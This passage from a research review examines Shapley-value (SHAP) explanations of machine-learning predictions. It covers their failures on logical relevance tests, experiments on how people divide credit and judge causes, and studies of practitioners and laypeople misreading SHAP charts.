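Most of the datasets are artificial logic problems. The calculations also treat every combination of values as equally likely. The 768 inputs for the meningitis tree are all the combinations its nine features allow, but a clinic would see some of these far more often than others, so 20% of possible inputs could be a much larger or smaller share of real patients. Huang and Marques-Silva report that their first experiments with baselines instead of averages produced even more failures on Boolean classifiers.

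Practitioners may not see the exact scores. On the six Boolean datasets, the SHAP package ranked the features in the same order as the exact scores for only 3.5% of the inputs, although the researchers gave it uniformly sampled data to match their assumptions. For almost 30% of inputs, it put more than eight pairs of features in the wrong order. These errors in the software's estimates are a separate problem from whether exact scores measure importance.

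### Is relevance the right test?

All these counts assume that an importance score should be zero for irrelevant features and non-zero for relevant ones. Other researchers have published few replies, but Huang and Marques-Silva answer several objections, some from comments on their earlier reports. One objection is that relevance and Shapley values may measure different things. Huang and Marques-Silva reply that if a score is zero for a decisive feature and largest for a useless one, they cannot see what it could mean that would not mislead people. They also cite a 2010 paper in which Erik Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko, who introduced an early Shapley method for explaining predictions, wrote that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a contribution of zero.

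The null-player axiom guarantees a score of zero only for a feature that never changes the payoff of any coalition. The rejected customer's income does change some payoffs, because half of all possible applicants get a loan but three quarters of those with high incomes do. Its score of 0.125 is therefore compatible with the axiom, even though income isn't needed to determine this customer's result.

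All of that score comes from orders in which income joins before customer status, because income adds nothing once the lender knows that the customer is a returning one. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) identifies this kind of averaging as a cause of the failures. It argues that every coalition makes sense in game theory, but some sets of features should not count in an explanation. *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* notes that the Shapley value cannot summarize the minimal sufficient sets because it depends on contributions to arbitrary sets. Later proposals repair the scores by building the game from sufficient sets instead of average outputs.

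Relevance is also a flawed standard because it ignores evidence against the outcome. Suppose a committee of three decides by majority, and two members vote yes while one votes no. If all combinations of votes are equally likely beforehand, the two yes votes score 1/3 each and the no vote scores −1/6. The no vote is irrelevant, since the two yes votes are enough to settle the result. Yet it counted against the proposal, so a negative score describes it well, even though the score would fail a test in which irrelevant features must score zero.

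The same thing happens in the meningitis tree. In one case that Huang and Marques-Silva highlight, the tree predicts the disease for a patient over five who has no petechiae (small spots of bleeding under the skin). Petechiae alone would be enough for the tree to predict the disease, so their absence is evidence against it. Their absence scores −0.14, compared with 0.36 for age and 0.04 each for two other relevant features. It is logically irrelevant, so this counts as a misordered pair. But a doctor might well want to know that the tree predicted the disease despite a missing symptom. A ranking by absolute size would hide this, because it mixes features that favoured the prediction with those that opposed it.

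Some of the scores counted as failures are therefore reasonable, and the published percentages do not separate them from the rest. The scores for the two-feature model are harder to defend. Everyone with the first feature gets an output of 1, whatever their second feature is. Yet the irrelevant second feature has a positive score, and because the prediction is above average, that feature appears to explain the result. The first feature's score of zero is an average of +0.25 and −0.25, but in the list of scores it looks the same as the zero of a feature that the model never uses.

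Huang and Marques-Silva argue that a single counterexample is enough to refute a theory. Their examples refute the claims that a score of zero means a feature played no part in the prediction and that the highest-ranked feature must have helped to settle it. The axioms imply neither claim. Someone who wants to know which facts were enough to settle a decision needs the sufficient sets. Shapley values can still be used to measure how each fact shifts the average output, provided that the reader doesn't take a zero as proof that the feature had no effect.

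## Do people divide credit as the Shapley value does?

A score can fail the logical test of relevance and still match the way people divide credit. Lundberg and Lee treated this match as a test of their method, SHAP, and they and their colleagues checked for it in 2017, 2018 and 2019. Other researchers have asked people to divide money or judge what caused an event, and their results cover cases the SHAP tests left out.

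### The SHAP developers' tests

All three studies recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. In 2017, Lundberg and Lee used two puzzles. In one, 30 people explained why a patient with a fever and a cough had a sickness score of 2. A patient with only one of these symptoms would have scored 5, and a patient with neither would have scored 0.

In the other puzzle, 52 people read a story about three men who together earned $1 for each question the best of them answered correctly. The first man got five right, the second got four and the third got none, so they made $5. The first man adds $5 if he joins before the second and $1 if he joins after. The second adds $4 if he joins before the first and nothing if he joins after. Averaging over the orders gives Shapley values of $3, $2 and $0.

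Lundberg and Lee report that people's answers to both puzzles agreed much more closely with SHAP than with LIME or DeepLIFT, two other methods of explaining predictions.

In 2018, Lundberg and colleagues showed 34 people Model A, the decision tree described earlier that outputs a high disease risk only for patients with both fever and cough. They told participants that having both symptoms had raised a person's risk from 20 to 80, and asked them to divide the 60 points between the symptoms. The most common answer was 30 each, which is also the split SHAP gives. Some people gave more to fever, which the tree checks first, and fewer gave more to cough, as the older Saabas method does.

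Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) report the largest set of cases in *Explainable AI for Trees*. They asked 33 people to explain sickness scores from four small models called AND, OR, XOR (one or the other but not both) and SUM. Fever and cough each added 2 points in every model, and every model except SUM could add 6 more, depending on the combination of those two symptoms. Headache never affected the score. Each participant explained three patients per model: one with only a headache, one with a headache and a cough, and one with all three symptoms.

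The researchers took the most popular division in each of the twelve cases as the human answer. Every method based on Shapley values matched it in all twelve, while the Saabas method differed from it in several.

### What a different rule would have answered

The agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because most of these cases would give the same answer under many other rules.

| Test | SHAP's answer | Axioms that already determine it |
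|---|---|---|
| Sickness score of 2 (2017) | 1 each | Efficiency, symmetry |
| Three men's profit (2017) | $3, $2, $0 | All four |
| Rise in disease risk (2018) | 30 each | Efficiency, symmetry |
| Twelve sickness scores (2019) | All to cough, or equal shares for fever and cough, where there is anything to divide | Efficiency, symmetry, null player |

The 2019 cases compared patients with healthy people. A patient with only a headache has a score of 0, so there is nothing to divide. If the patient also has a cough, only the cough changes the score. If the patient has all three symptoms, fever and cough are interchangeable. The rule that gives nothing to symptoms that never change the score, and divides the score equally among the others, would therefore also have matched people's answers in all twelve cases. These cases count against the Saabas method, which can treat interchangeable features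 unequally, but they are no evidence that people average marginal contributions over every order.

The three men's profit is the only case in which SHAP gives two contributors different amounts. Even there, a simpler rule produces nearly the same division. Splitting the $5 in proportion to correct answers gives the first two men $2.78 and $2.22, which round to SHAP's $3 and $2.

The samples were also small, and the 2017 and 2019 papers compare SHAP only with the most common answer, which may have come from less than half of the participants.

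None of the tests varied the population or used correlated features. The 2019 study used a single healthy population with independent features. The 2018 test did not measure whether people's answers would change, as SHAP values would, if coughs were much more common.

The Shapley values in the first 2017 puzzle are even more sensitive to the comparison group. Compared with people who have no symptoms, the patient's fever and cough each have a Shapley value of +1. Compared with a population in which each symptom independently affects half the people, each has a value of −0.5, because the patient's sickness score of 2 is below the average of 3. The agreement that Lundberg and Lee found between people's answers and Shapley values therefore applies to one choice of comparison group.

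### Sharing the musicians' fee

The example of the three musicians comes from an experiment in de Clippel and Rozen's *Fairness through the Lens of Cooperative Game Theory* (2020) on how impartial observers divide money when some groups can earn more than others. In the musicians version, 85 people read what each pair and the full trio could earn, then divided the trio's fee. The participants' own payment did not depend on how they divided it.

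| Division of the $900 | Musician 1 | Musician 2 | Musician 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | $300 | $300 | $300 |
| Participants' average | $374 | $296 | $231 |
| Shapley value | $400 | $300 | $200 |

About a third of participants split the fee equally. Most of the others gave some weight to what the pairs could earn, so the average division fell between the equal split and the Shapley value.

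De Clippel and Rozen also ran two laboratory versions with real recipients. Each recipient had a basket of imaginary objects, such as a left shoe or a bicycle wheel, that were worth money only in combination with objects from someone else's basket. The recipients earned their objects by answering quiz questions in one version and received them at random in the other. Across all three versions, the researchers analysed the choices of 274 people, after leaving out 12 who divided the money unequally even when the recipients were interchangeable.

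A simple mixture describes the average choices well:

$$\text{share}_i=\delta\,\phi_i+(1-\delta)\,\frac{v(N)}{n}$$

Here $\delta$ is the weight on the Shapley value, and $1-\delta$ is the weight on an equal split. The estimated $\delta$ was 0.37 in both laboratory versions and 0.61 for the musicians. With a single $\delta$ for all the games in a version, the mixture accounted for about 98–99% of the variation in how far average shares departed from equality.

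The null-player axiom was the one people rejected. When two musicians could earn $600 together and a third added nothing to any group, participants still gave the third $95 on average. In the laboratory versions, with $60 to divide, they gave the null player an average of $11 or $13. In each version, only 27–35% of participants gave this player nothing.

Additivity fit the average splits much better. One pair of games differed only in that the full group earned $30 more, which under additivity should raise each person's share by $10. In the quiz version, the average shares rose by $10.01, $10.15 and $9.84. But among people who split at least one of the two games unequally, only 14 to 24 in each version raised every share by exactly $10.

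These results explain why a single number is enough to describe the averages. One of the simple games from the proof of Shapley's theorem pays an amount $c$ to any group that includes players 1 and 2. Without the null-player axiom, player 3 can receive some fraction $t$ of $c$. Symmetry and additivity then require the same $t$ for every pair of players, so only $t$ is left to choose. The result is the Shapley value when $t=0$, an equal split when $t=1/3$, and the mixture with $\delta=1-3t$ in between. This argument applies to games with three players who earn nothing alone, as in every game in the experiment.

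### What each person could earn alone

d'Eon and Larson (2020), in *Testing Axioms Against Human Reward Divisions in Cooperative Games*, dropped that restriction. Their participants, also from Mechanical Turk, divided 60 pieces of gold among three characters playing an online video game. A table listed what each character could earn alone, in pairs and as a group. After removing people who answered too quickly or nonsensically, the researchers had 75 participants in one experiment and 74 in another.

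The first experiment compared games that had the same Shapley values but in which the characters differed either only in what they could earn alone or only in what their pairs could earn. People divided the gold more unequally when the characters differed in solo earnings. In one game, the characters could earn 40, 10 and 10 alone, every pair could earn 60, and the Shapley values were 30, 15 and 15. Fourteen people gave shares close to 40, 10 and 10. Only three did so when solo and pair earnings contributed equally to the same Shapley values.

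In the second experiment, a split based on what each player earned alone would differ from the Shapley value. The full group earned 60 in all 17 games, two of which are shown below.

| Alone (A, B, C) | Pairs (AB, AC, BC) | Shapley values | Where most answers lay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 0, 0 | 40, 10, 20 | 25, 25, 10 | Between an equal split and 60, 0, 0 |
| 10, 10, 0 | 30, 40, 10 | 30, 15, 15 | Between an equal split and 30, 30, 0 |

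In the first game, A and B have the same Shapley value. B earns nothing alone but adds more than A does when joining C. Most participants still favoured A, the only character who could earn anything alone. In the second game, A has twice B's Shapley value, but people treated the two alike because they could earn the same amount alone. In four of the six games with Shapley values of 30, 15 and 15, nobody chose those values.

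Here too, people usually violated the null-player axiom. Only 11% of divisions gave nothing to a character who never added anything, and shares of 5, 10 and 15 were common.

People also violated additivity, though less dramatically. Some games differed only in that each character could earn an extra 5 alone. This does not change the Shapley values, because each character's extra solo earnings are offset by smaller contributions when joining someone else. Under additivity and symmetry, people's divisions should not change either. The divisions stayed the same in 58% of comparisons, most of which came from people who split everything equally. In the games with Shapley values of 25, 25 and 10, the shares of A and C changed by more than chance would explain. The evidence was weaker in the other set of games.

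Still, about 87% of divisions gave interchangeable characters equal shares. When one character added at least as much as another to every group, that character received at least as large a share in 89% of divisions in the first experiment and 96% in the second. The Shapley value also has this property, so in these cases people mostly ranked the characters as it does. Their rankings differed from the Shapley value's when one character was more useful alone and another was more useful with others.

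### Why the two studies differ

De Clippel and Rozen set all solo earnings to zero to keep the problems simple, so participants could not favour people who earned more alone. Their tests of additivity changed only what pairs or the whole group could earn. The mixture of an equal split and the Shapley value may therefore describe the games they studied but not the wider class of games that d'Eon and Larson used. D'Eon and Larson tried a more flexible family of rules that can treat solo and pair earnings differently. Even with an allowance of 10 pieces of gold for error, it described only about 40% of participants, most of whom always split equally.

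The participants and stories also differed. De Clippel and Rozen recruited mostly university students. One of d'Eon and Larson's participants said that groups in online games usually share their loot equally, whatever each member contributed. That custom could help explain why equal splits were so common, but not why the unequal splits followed solo earnings.

The games that SHAP builds from models usually resemble those of d'Eon and Larson, because a feature's solo contribution, the change in the average output when it becomes the only known feature, is rarely zero. The Shapley formula gives this contribution a weight of $1/n$, which is one third for three features and one tenth for ten. If people focus on what a feature does by itself, as they seem to when dividing credit among people, their judgements could diverge further from SHAP's as the number of features grows. Both studies use three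 players, so neither tests this.

### Rare causes

Experiments with money cannot show whether people adjust credit to a background distribution, because a musician's fee does not depend on how common good musicians are. Research on causal judgement is more relevant. *Normality and actual causal strength* (Icard, Kominsky and Knobe, 2017) reviews how people choose among several causes of an event when some are more normal than others.

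Suppose a professor needs two committees to approve a request for a computer, and both approve it. People more readily say that a committee's approval caused the professor to get the computer if that committee almost never approves anything. This matches SHAP's behavior for a model that requires both features, where the attribution $\phi_1=\tfrac12(1-p_1)(1+p_2)$ rises as feature 1 becomes rarer (as $p_1$ falls).

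A feature's Shapley value also falls as the other feature becomes rarer, and so does the credit people give it. In an experiment that Icard and colleagues describe, a player wins if a coin lands heads and two dice total more than a certain number. The player throws heads and a double six, and wins. People gave the coin less credit when the dice had to total more than 11 than when they had to total more than 2. The coin's SHAP score would also fall, from 0.49 to 0.26.

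*Quantitative causal selection patterns in token causation* (Morris, Phillips and colleagues, 2019) measured both effects. Participants read about a man called Joe who had to draw a green ball from one box and a blue ball from another to win a dollar, and did. The researchers varied the proportions of green and blue balls from 10% to 100%, giving 100 combinations, and 999 people rated how far they agreed that drawing the green ball caused Joe to win. Ratings rose when green was rarer and fell when blue was rarer, as the Shapley formula predicts.

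People's ratings match the Shapley value only in the direction they move. As the share of green balls goes from 10% to 90%, green's Shapley value falls by eight ninths. People's average ratings moved much less, and about 70% of them lay between 4 and 6 on a nine-point scale. When blue was certain, how rare green was made no difference to the ratings unless green was certain too, but the Shapley value would still fall steadily from 0.9 to 0.1 as green became more common. The ratings also changed sharply when green went from 90% to 100%, where the Shapley value has no jump.

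### When either cause would have been enough

The agreement ends when each cause is sufficient by itself. Take a model that outputs 1 if a person has either of two independent features, and apply it to someone who has both. As before, the features occur in fractions $p_1$ and $p_2$ of the population. With neither feature known, the average output is $1-(1-p_1)(1-p_2)$. With either one known, the output is certain to be 1. Whichever feature joins first therefore adds $(1-p_1)(1-p_2)$, and the other adds nothing. Averaging the two orders gives

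$$\phi_1=\phi_2=\tfrac12(1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

The two features get equal scores here, no matter how rare one is and how common the other, because knowing either one is enough to determine the output.

When either committee can approve the computer and both do, people split the credit unequally, giving less to the committee that almost never approves. Icard and colleagues predicted this reversal from a model of causal judgement, then confirmed it in two experiments. In their model, people imagine alternatives to what happened, and they imagine normal events more often than abnormal ones. If they imagine a cause being absent, they ask whether the outcome would have failed to occur. If they imagine it being present, they ask whether it would have been enough to produce the outcome. When either cause suffices and both are present, the outcome would have occurred without the cause, so imagining it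 absent lowers its credit. The cause would also have been enough by itself, so imagining it present raises its credit. A common cause gets more credit because people more often imagine it being present.

If people imagine each event as often as it really occurs, the model gives feature 1 a strength of $1-p_1(1-p_2)$ when both features are necessary and $p_1$ when either is enough. The table compares these strengths with Shapley values for one feature that occurs in 20% of the population and another that occurs in 80%.

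| | Rare feature (20%) | Common feature (80%) |
|---|---|---|
| Both necessary: Shapley value | 0.72 | 0.12 |
| Both necessary: Icard and colleagues' model | 0.96 | 0.36 |
| Either enough: Shapley value | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Either enough: Icard and colleagues' model | 0.20 | 0.80 |

The two measures use different scales, so only the order within each row matters.

Morris and colleagues tested this case with another 1,013 people, telling them that Joe would win with either a green ball or a blue one. He again drew both. People rated green as less of a cause when it was rarer, as Icard and colleagues' model predicts. The Shapley value instead rises for both features when green is rarer. People also rated green slightly lower when blue was more common, which the Shapley value predicts but Icard and colleagues' model does not.

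Morris and colleagues also tested an older measure of causal strength, which is how much learning that an event occurred raises the probability of the outcome. In SHAP's terms, this is the feature's solo contribution. When either ball is enough, it equals $(1-p_1)(1-p_2)$, twice the Shapley value, so the two measures have the same correlation with people's ratings. Icard and colleagues' model had a correlation of 0.64, significantly higher than that of any other measure in the study. When both balls were necessary, the older measure and the model did equally well, each with a correlation of 0.73. *Inflated inflation and superseded supersession* reports an experiment with 1,008 people that supported two further predictions of the same model.

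People's ratings differ most from Shapley values when one cause is certain. If every ball in the second box is blue, Joe was bound to win, so green has a Shapley value of zero. People still tended to agree that drawing green caused the win, with an average rating of 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone who shares their intuitions could misread a SHAP value of zero, which here means only that the output was already certain.

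People also judge what is normal by rules about how others should behave, which a background distribution leaves out. Icard and colleagues describe a study in which a receptionist runs out of pens after an administrative assistant and a professor each take one. Until then, assistants had never taken pens, although they were allowed to, and professors always had, although they were forbidden to. Participants tended to say that the professor had caused the problem. If a model predicted the shortage from these two events, SHAP would assign all the credit to the assistant and none to the professor, because professors always take pens.

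### Are people a fair test for features?

Defenders of SHAP can object that dividing money among people raises questions about equality and what each person has earned or is owed, which do not arise for features. A musician who adds nothing to the fee might still be owed a share for turning up and playing, but this reasoning does not apply to a blood pressure reading used in a prediction.

The evidence for this objection is good in the case of null players. In the 2019 SHAP test, the most popular answers gave headache no credit, in line with the axiom. In the experiments with money, most people gave the null player something. The contrast suggests that they were being generous to a person and would not be generous to a feature that a model ignores. De Clippel and Rozen's results also show that the story affects how people divide credit, since the weight on the Shapley value was 0.37 for baskets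 of objects and 0.61 for musicians.

It is less clear how much the division depended on what recipients deserved. People divided the money in almost the same way whether recipients had earned their baskets in a quiz or received them at random, so they do not seem to have been rewarding effort. But participants did not know how hard the quiz was or how answers translated into money, and de Clippel and Rozen suggest that many may have treated the earned baskets as random.

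People may emphasize solo earnings for either of two reasons. One is fairness: someone who can earn 40 alone might refuse to join a group for less, so paying that person more may seem fair. This reason wouldn't apply to features, which can't choose to work alone. The other is that solo earnings are the easiest numbers in the table to understand, in which case people judging a model might also focus on what each feature does by itself. An experiment that replaced the characters with features and kept the payoffs the same could help separate these explanations.

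The objection has less force against the experiments on causes. Joe's green ball does not deserve anything, and people's ratings still departed from the Shapley value when either ball was enough to win. A different weakness of these experiments is that they asked people to rate one cause rather than divide a fixed total, so someone could agree fully that green caused the win and also that blue did. *Plural Causes* reports that people may select more than one cause as especially important. SHAP's efficiency axiom rules this out, because more credit for one feature leaves less for the others.

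Setting aside experiments with money would also mean setting aside the best evidence for SHAP, which is Lundberg and Lee's puzzle about the three men. It is the only one of the developers' tests in which SHAP gives two contributors different positive shares, and it too is about how people should divide what they earned.

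## Can people use the scores to question a decision or judge a model?

Kumar and colleagues test Shapley values against three purposes of explanation from *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018). An explanation of a decision, such as a loan refusal, is meant to respect people's dignity by giving them reasons, teach them how to get a different result, and let everyone debate whether the model's rules are justifiable. Kumar and colleagues conclude that Shapley values are not naturally suited to any of these purposes.

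### Why this outcome and not another?

It is hard to measure whether an explanation shows respect, so Kumar and colleagues ask instead whether Shapley values resemble the explanations people give each other. They rely on Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of research in philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. According to Miller, people explain an event by contrasting it with something else that could have happened ("Why P rather than Q?"), and they pick out one or two causes instead of listing them all. *Explainable AI* (2017) cites the philosopher Peter Lipton's point that contrastive questions are often easier to answer because only the differences between the two cases matter.

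SHAP scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction, so they explain why the model gave this output rather than the average one. Kumar and colleagues object that the average may be an outcome that nobody expected or could receive. If a model outputs 1 for approval and 0 for rejection, and approves 70% of applicants, the average output is 0.7, which no applicant can get. Choosing a reference group, as Merrick and Taly recommend, solves this problem by comparing the applicant with real people.

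Choosing a reference group does not identify the causes that matter most to the listener. Each marginal contribution is a contrast that shows what changes when one feature becomes known and certain others are already known. A Shapley value averages these contrasts over every coalition. Kumar and colleagues doubt that this average is a sensible summary, because people find some contrasts more meaningful than others.

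Kumar and colleagues use an example that Miller adapts from Lipton. In one species of beetle, the wings grow unusually long at certain temperatures if the beetle has either of two mutations, M1 or M2. Lipton argues that people prefer necessary causes to sufficient ones. To explain why one beetle has long wings and another does not, they would therefore cite the temperature, which is necessary for long wings, even if they knew that the long-winged beetle had M1. Kumar and colleagues think this preference conflicts with dividing the credit among the temperature and the mutations.

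A calculation shows how much the scores depend on the comparison. Suppose a model outputs 1 for long wings and 0 otherwise, and the beetle has M1 but not M2.

| Compared with | Temperature | M1 | M2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A beetle with no mutation, kept at an ordinary temperature | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A beetle with M1, kept at an ordinary temperature | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A beetle with no mutation, kept at the same temperature | 0 | 1 | 0 |
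| A population with half the beetles at that temperature and 10% having each mutation, all independently | 0.29 | 0.645 | −0.03 |

The second row gives Lipton's answer, but only because the analyst has already chosen a beetle that differs only in temperature. In the last row, M1 gets the most credit because it is rare. The experiments on causal judgement described earlier found that people also give more credit to the rarer of two necessary causes, and this particular beetle needed M1 to grow long wings. Some people may therefore not share Lipton's preference.

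Showing only the two or three largest scores would make the explanation more selective. But Miller describes explanation as social, meaning that the explainer also considers what the listener already believes. If the first feature is a missed payment that a bank's customer already knows about, the customer may learn more from the fourth.

The argument also depends on the assumption that a respectful explanation should resemble an everyday one. That is debatable, since a court can show respect for the losing side by addressing every consideration, including minor ones. Kumar and colleagues' other two arguments do not depend on it, because they concern what people can do with the scores.

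### What should the person change?

Kumar and colleagues illustrate the second purpose with a model that has one feature:

$$f(x)=2-(x-1)^2$$

The feature follows a standard normal distribution, so its mean is 0 and its variance is 1. The average of $(X-1)^2$ is the variance plus the squared distance between the mean and 1, which comes to 2. The average output is therefore 0. With only one feature, the Shapley value is the output minus this average:

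| Person's $x$ | Output | Shapley value | Change that would raise the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −2 | −2 | Increase $x$ |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | Increase $x$ |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | None |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | Decrease $x$ |
| 3 | −2 | −2 | Decrease $x$ |

Someone with $x=1$ already has the highest possible output, so any change in $x$ would lower it. But because their score is +2 and their value is above the average, they might conclude that a higher value would be better. People with values of 0 and 2 have the same score but need to move in opposite directions to raise their output.

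The mistaken conclusion would be reasonable for a linear model, where dividing a feature's score by the person's value minus the average gives the effect of raising the feature by 1. In this example, the same calculation gives $2/(1-0)=2$, but the slope of the curve at $x=1$ is 0. Even in a linear model, the score's sign alone doesn't tell people whether to raise or lower the feature, as in the earlier job-tenure example.

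Comparing the person with someone who got the desired outcome doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a lender approves only applicants who have both a steady job and a clean payment record, and it rejects someone who has neither. Compared with an accepted applicant, each feature scores −0.5. Getting a steady job alone would not change the decision, but the applicant could read the score as meaning that it would get them halfway to approval.

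The effect of changing only one feature is that feature's marginal contribution when it joins last, which is zero here. The Shapley value averages this zero with the feature's contributions in the other orders, where some of the applicant's other features still have the accepted person's values when the feature joins.

Kumar and colleagues contrast Shapley values with methods designed for this purpose. A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would produce the desired output, such as paying off a certain amount of debt. Some of these methods consider only changes the person could make. Shapley values were not meant to give such advice, so the example shows a danger in how people might use them, not an error in the calculation.

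### Is the model's rule acceptable?

Deciding whether a model's rule is acceptable is a normative evaluation, a judgement about what the model should do. Kumar and colleagues describe this as the main use of Shapley explanations, both for checking a model during development and for reviewing individual decisions. The evaluation requires knowing what the rule is, why it predicts the outcome, and whether that reason justifies using it. People can't fully work out even what the rule is from a list of scores.

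Suppose one lender subtracts 0.2 points from an applicant's credit score for every year of age, and the average applicant is 40. Another subtracts 5 points from everyone aged 60 or over, who make up a fifth of applicants. If neither model uses age in any other way, a 60-year-old's Shapley value for age is −4 under both. A regulator might well object more strongly to the second lender's sudden penalty at 60. Other applicants' Shapley values would reveal the difference, since a 59-year-old would get −3.8 from the first lender and +1 from the second. But someone contesting a single decision usually sees only their own values.

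Knowing exactly what rule a model follows would still not show whether the rule is justified. A well-known model of pneumonia risk predicted that patients with asthma were less likely to die. These patients did die less often in the data, but only because they had received earlier and more intensive care. A correct attribution would show that asthma lowered the predicted risk, but a doctor would also need to know how the hospital had treated these patients to see why sending them home would be dangerous.

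Selbst and Barocas argue that people usually rely on intuition to judge a model from a description of it, often without acknowledging this. Intuition is a poor guide when the reason for using machine learning is to find patterns that people wouldn't expect. They therefore call for explanations of how developers built the model, as well as of the model itself.

Kumar and colleagues list questions a data scientist might need to answer, such as whether someone processed a feature incorrectly, whether the model relies on a spurious correlation, and whether dropping a feature would improve accuracy. They doubt that a data scientist can answer any of these directly from Shapley values, but accept that the values can suggest where to look. An unexpectedly high score for postcode could be a reason to compare refusal rates, as in the redlining example.

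### How data scientists have read the scores

Most of the evidence on how professionals read SHAP output is several years old. Kumar and colleagues cite fieldwork that Passi and Jackson published in 2018 about a corporate data science team. In one meeting, project managers decided that a model was useful because the features ranked most important matched their business intuitions. When other features looked odd, a data scientist reminded them that such models use complex mathematics and can reveal things people don't know. The managers thus counted expected results in the model's favour and had a reason not to count unexpected ones against it.

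In a more direct test, reported in *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues gave 11 data scientists at a technology company a model that predicted people's incomes, along with charts from one of two tools. Five used SHAP and six used a generalized additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate curve for each feature and can be read directly from those curves.

The researchers had planted errors in the data. For example, they replaced the ages of 10% of high earners with 38, which made predicted income spike at that age. Only four of the 11 participants noticed a problem with the ages, and three recognised that two education columns contained the same information, which can split the apparent importance of education between them. On average, participants found 2.5 of the six issues in the test, yet rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7.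 Some trusted the tools because they were popular and publicly available, but one SHAP user lost faith in the tool after failing to work out what the scores meant.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists, showing SHAP charts to 97 and GAM charts to 100, and asked them to describe what the axes represented. The table gives the combined results for both tools, for the score axis in explanations of individual predictions.

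| Description of the score axis | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Accurate | 5.6% |
| Partially accurate | 16.4% |
| Repeated the axis title | 23.4% |
| Wrong | 54.6% |

In many of the wrong answers, participants confused the scores with the model's predictions or with the true outcomes in the data. The study does not give separate figures for SHAP, but SHAP users were less accurate than GAM users on multiple-choice questions about the charts.

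About half the participants saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. These participants had less confidence in the model but were not significantly less willing to deploy it. More experienced participants read the charts more accurately and were more cautious about deployment. The survey was a hypothetical exercise, and people responsible for a real product might have checked more carefully.

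A year later, Okeson, Caruana and colleagues reported in *Summarize with Caution* that all ten developers they interviewed used global rankings based on average absolute scores, even though they knew of some of the pitfalls. The researchers then showed seven of them rankings based on four other summaries of the same scores. These developers became less certain that they understood the model, because they could now see details that the average had hidden. They also worried about how long it would take to compare several rankings in their everyday work.

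A later experiment suggests that explanation charts can make people less careful. In *Interpretability Gone Bad*, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) asked 119 machine-learning practitioners questions about a dataset and a model. Some had only ordinary data-science tools, while others also had static SHAP charts, static GAM charts or interactive dashboards. Those with the static charts spent about a fifth as long as those with only the ordinary tools, and their answers were 17% less accurate. The researchers think people settled for an answer that seemed good enough. The interactive dashboards took more mental effort and didn't solve the problem.

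### What lawyers and applicants make of them

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people the right to contest certain fully automated decisions. In *The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025), legal experts judged whether several types of explanation would help a bank's customer contest a credit refusal. Nine experts completed a questionnaire about a fictional case, and the researchers held six follow-up interviews.

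The experts found the global SHAP chart hard to understand and unsuitable for exercising a customer's rights. One saw no way to use it to build a coherent argument for someone's creditworthiness. The experts disagreed about the local SHAP charts, which some thought helped explain the model and others found uninformative or possibly misleading. This is a small sample of specialists, and the bank's customers might have reacted differently, but a lawyer helping someone contest a refusal would probably have similar difficulties.

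In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) first interviewed nine people without specialist training about a model that scored applications for a higher credit limit. All nine could tell from a SHAP chart which features had contributed most and whether each contribution was positive or negative. But four also used the chart to predict what would happen if a feature increased, and three used it to advise the applicant on what to change. One participant assumed that the features with negative scores must have low values, so the applicant should increase them. Kumar and colleagues warn against this mistake in their one-feature example.

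The researchers then ran an online study with 316 people. In one group, 54 people saw SHAP charts with a short note on what the charts showed. They correctly answered 67.6% of the questions that were answerable from the charts. For the other questions, such as whether the predicted score would rise if a feature increased, the correct response was "cannot tell from this explanation". They chose it only 28.7% of the time. Some may have avoided this response because it sounded like giving up, so fewer people may have held a firm but mistaken belief than the figure suggests.

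Xuan and colleagues reduced the problem by having another group practise with a chatbot that told them when a SHAP chart couldn't answer their question and then showed them an explanation that could. When tested later without the chatbot, this group recognised 65.7% of the unanswerable questions, but they did not rate the SHAP charts as significantly easier to understand than the first group did. People's own ratings are therefore weak evidence of whether they understand an explanation. This matters for studies such as *ContextualSHAP* (2025), in which laypeople rated SHAP charts as easier to understand when they came with generated text.

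### Do other explanations avoid these problems?

Kumar and colleagues concede that many of their criticisms also apply to other explanation methods. Xuan and colleagues' interviews support this. All nine participants understood that a counterfactual explanation described changes that would produce a different outcome, but seven wrongly assumed that the features to change were also the most important ones in the original prediction. Participants also misread charts that show how one person's prediction varies with a single feature. In the online study, people recognised only 16.4% of the unanswerable questions about these charts, which was worse than for SHAP.

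The legal experts also had mixed views on counterfactual explanations. They appreciated the information on individual features, and one thought customers would like being shown how to improve their creditworthiness. But the same expert could not see how these explanations would help assess the risk of discrimination. For example, an applicant could learn that earning another €5,000 would have been enough, but not that the bank accepts lower incomes from other applicants.

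Babic and Cohen (2023) argue more broadly, in *The Algorithmic Explainability 'Bait and Switch'*, that explanations added to an opaque model are of little value to legislators who want transparent decisions. They prefer models that people can interpret directly, even if these are sometimes less accurate.

The 2020 survey gives some support to that preference because GAM users read their charts more accurately than SHAP users did and found the task less demanding. But the two groups saw different models and charts, so the model's simplicity may not be the only reason. GAMs also did not prevent overconfidence. One GAM user noticed the artificial spike in income at age 38, could not explain it, and concluded that it made sense because the chart showed it so clearly.

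## Do Shapley explanations help people decide better?

People can misread parts of a chart and still make better decisions with it than without it. To test whether an explanation helps, researchers have to give people similar cases with and without it and check their decisions against the correct answers, which few have done for Shapley values.

### How often researchers test explanations on people

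Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in a large research database. Only 253 had a title or abstract that mentioned something like user testing or human evaluation. The researchers read those 253 and found that 128, or 0.7% of the 18,254, had tested an explanation method on people.

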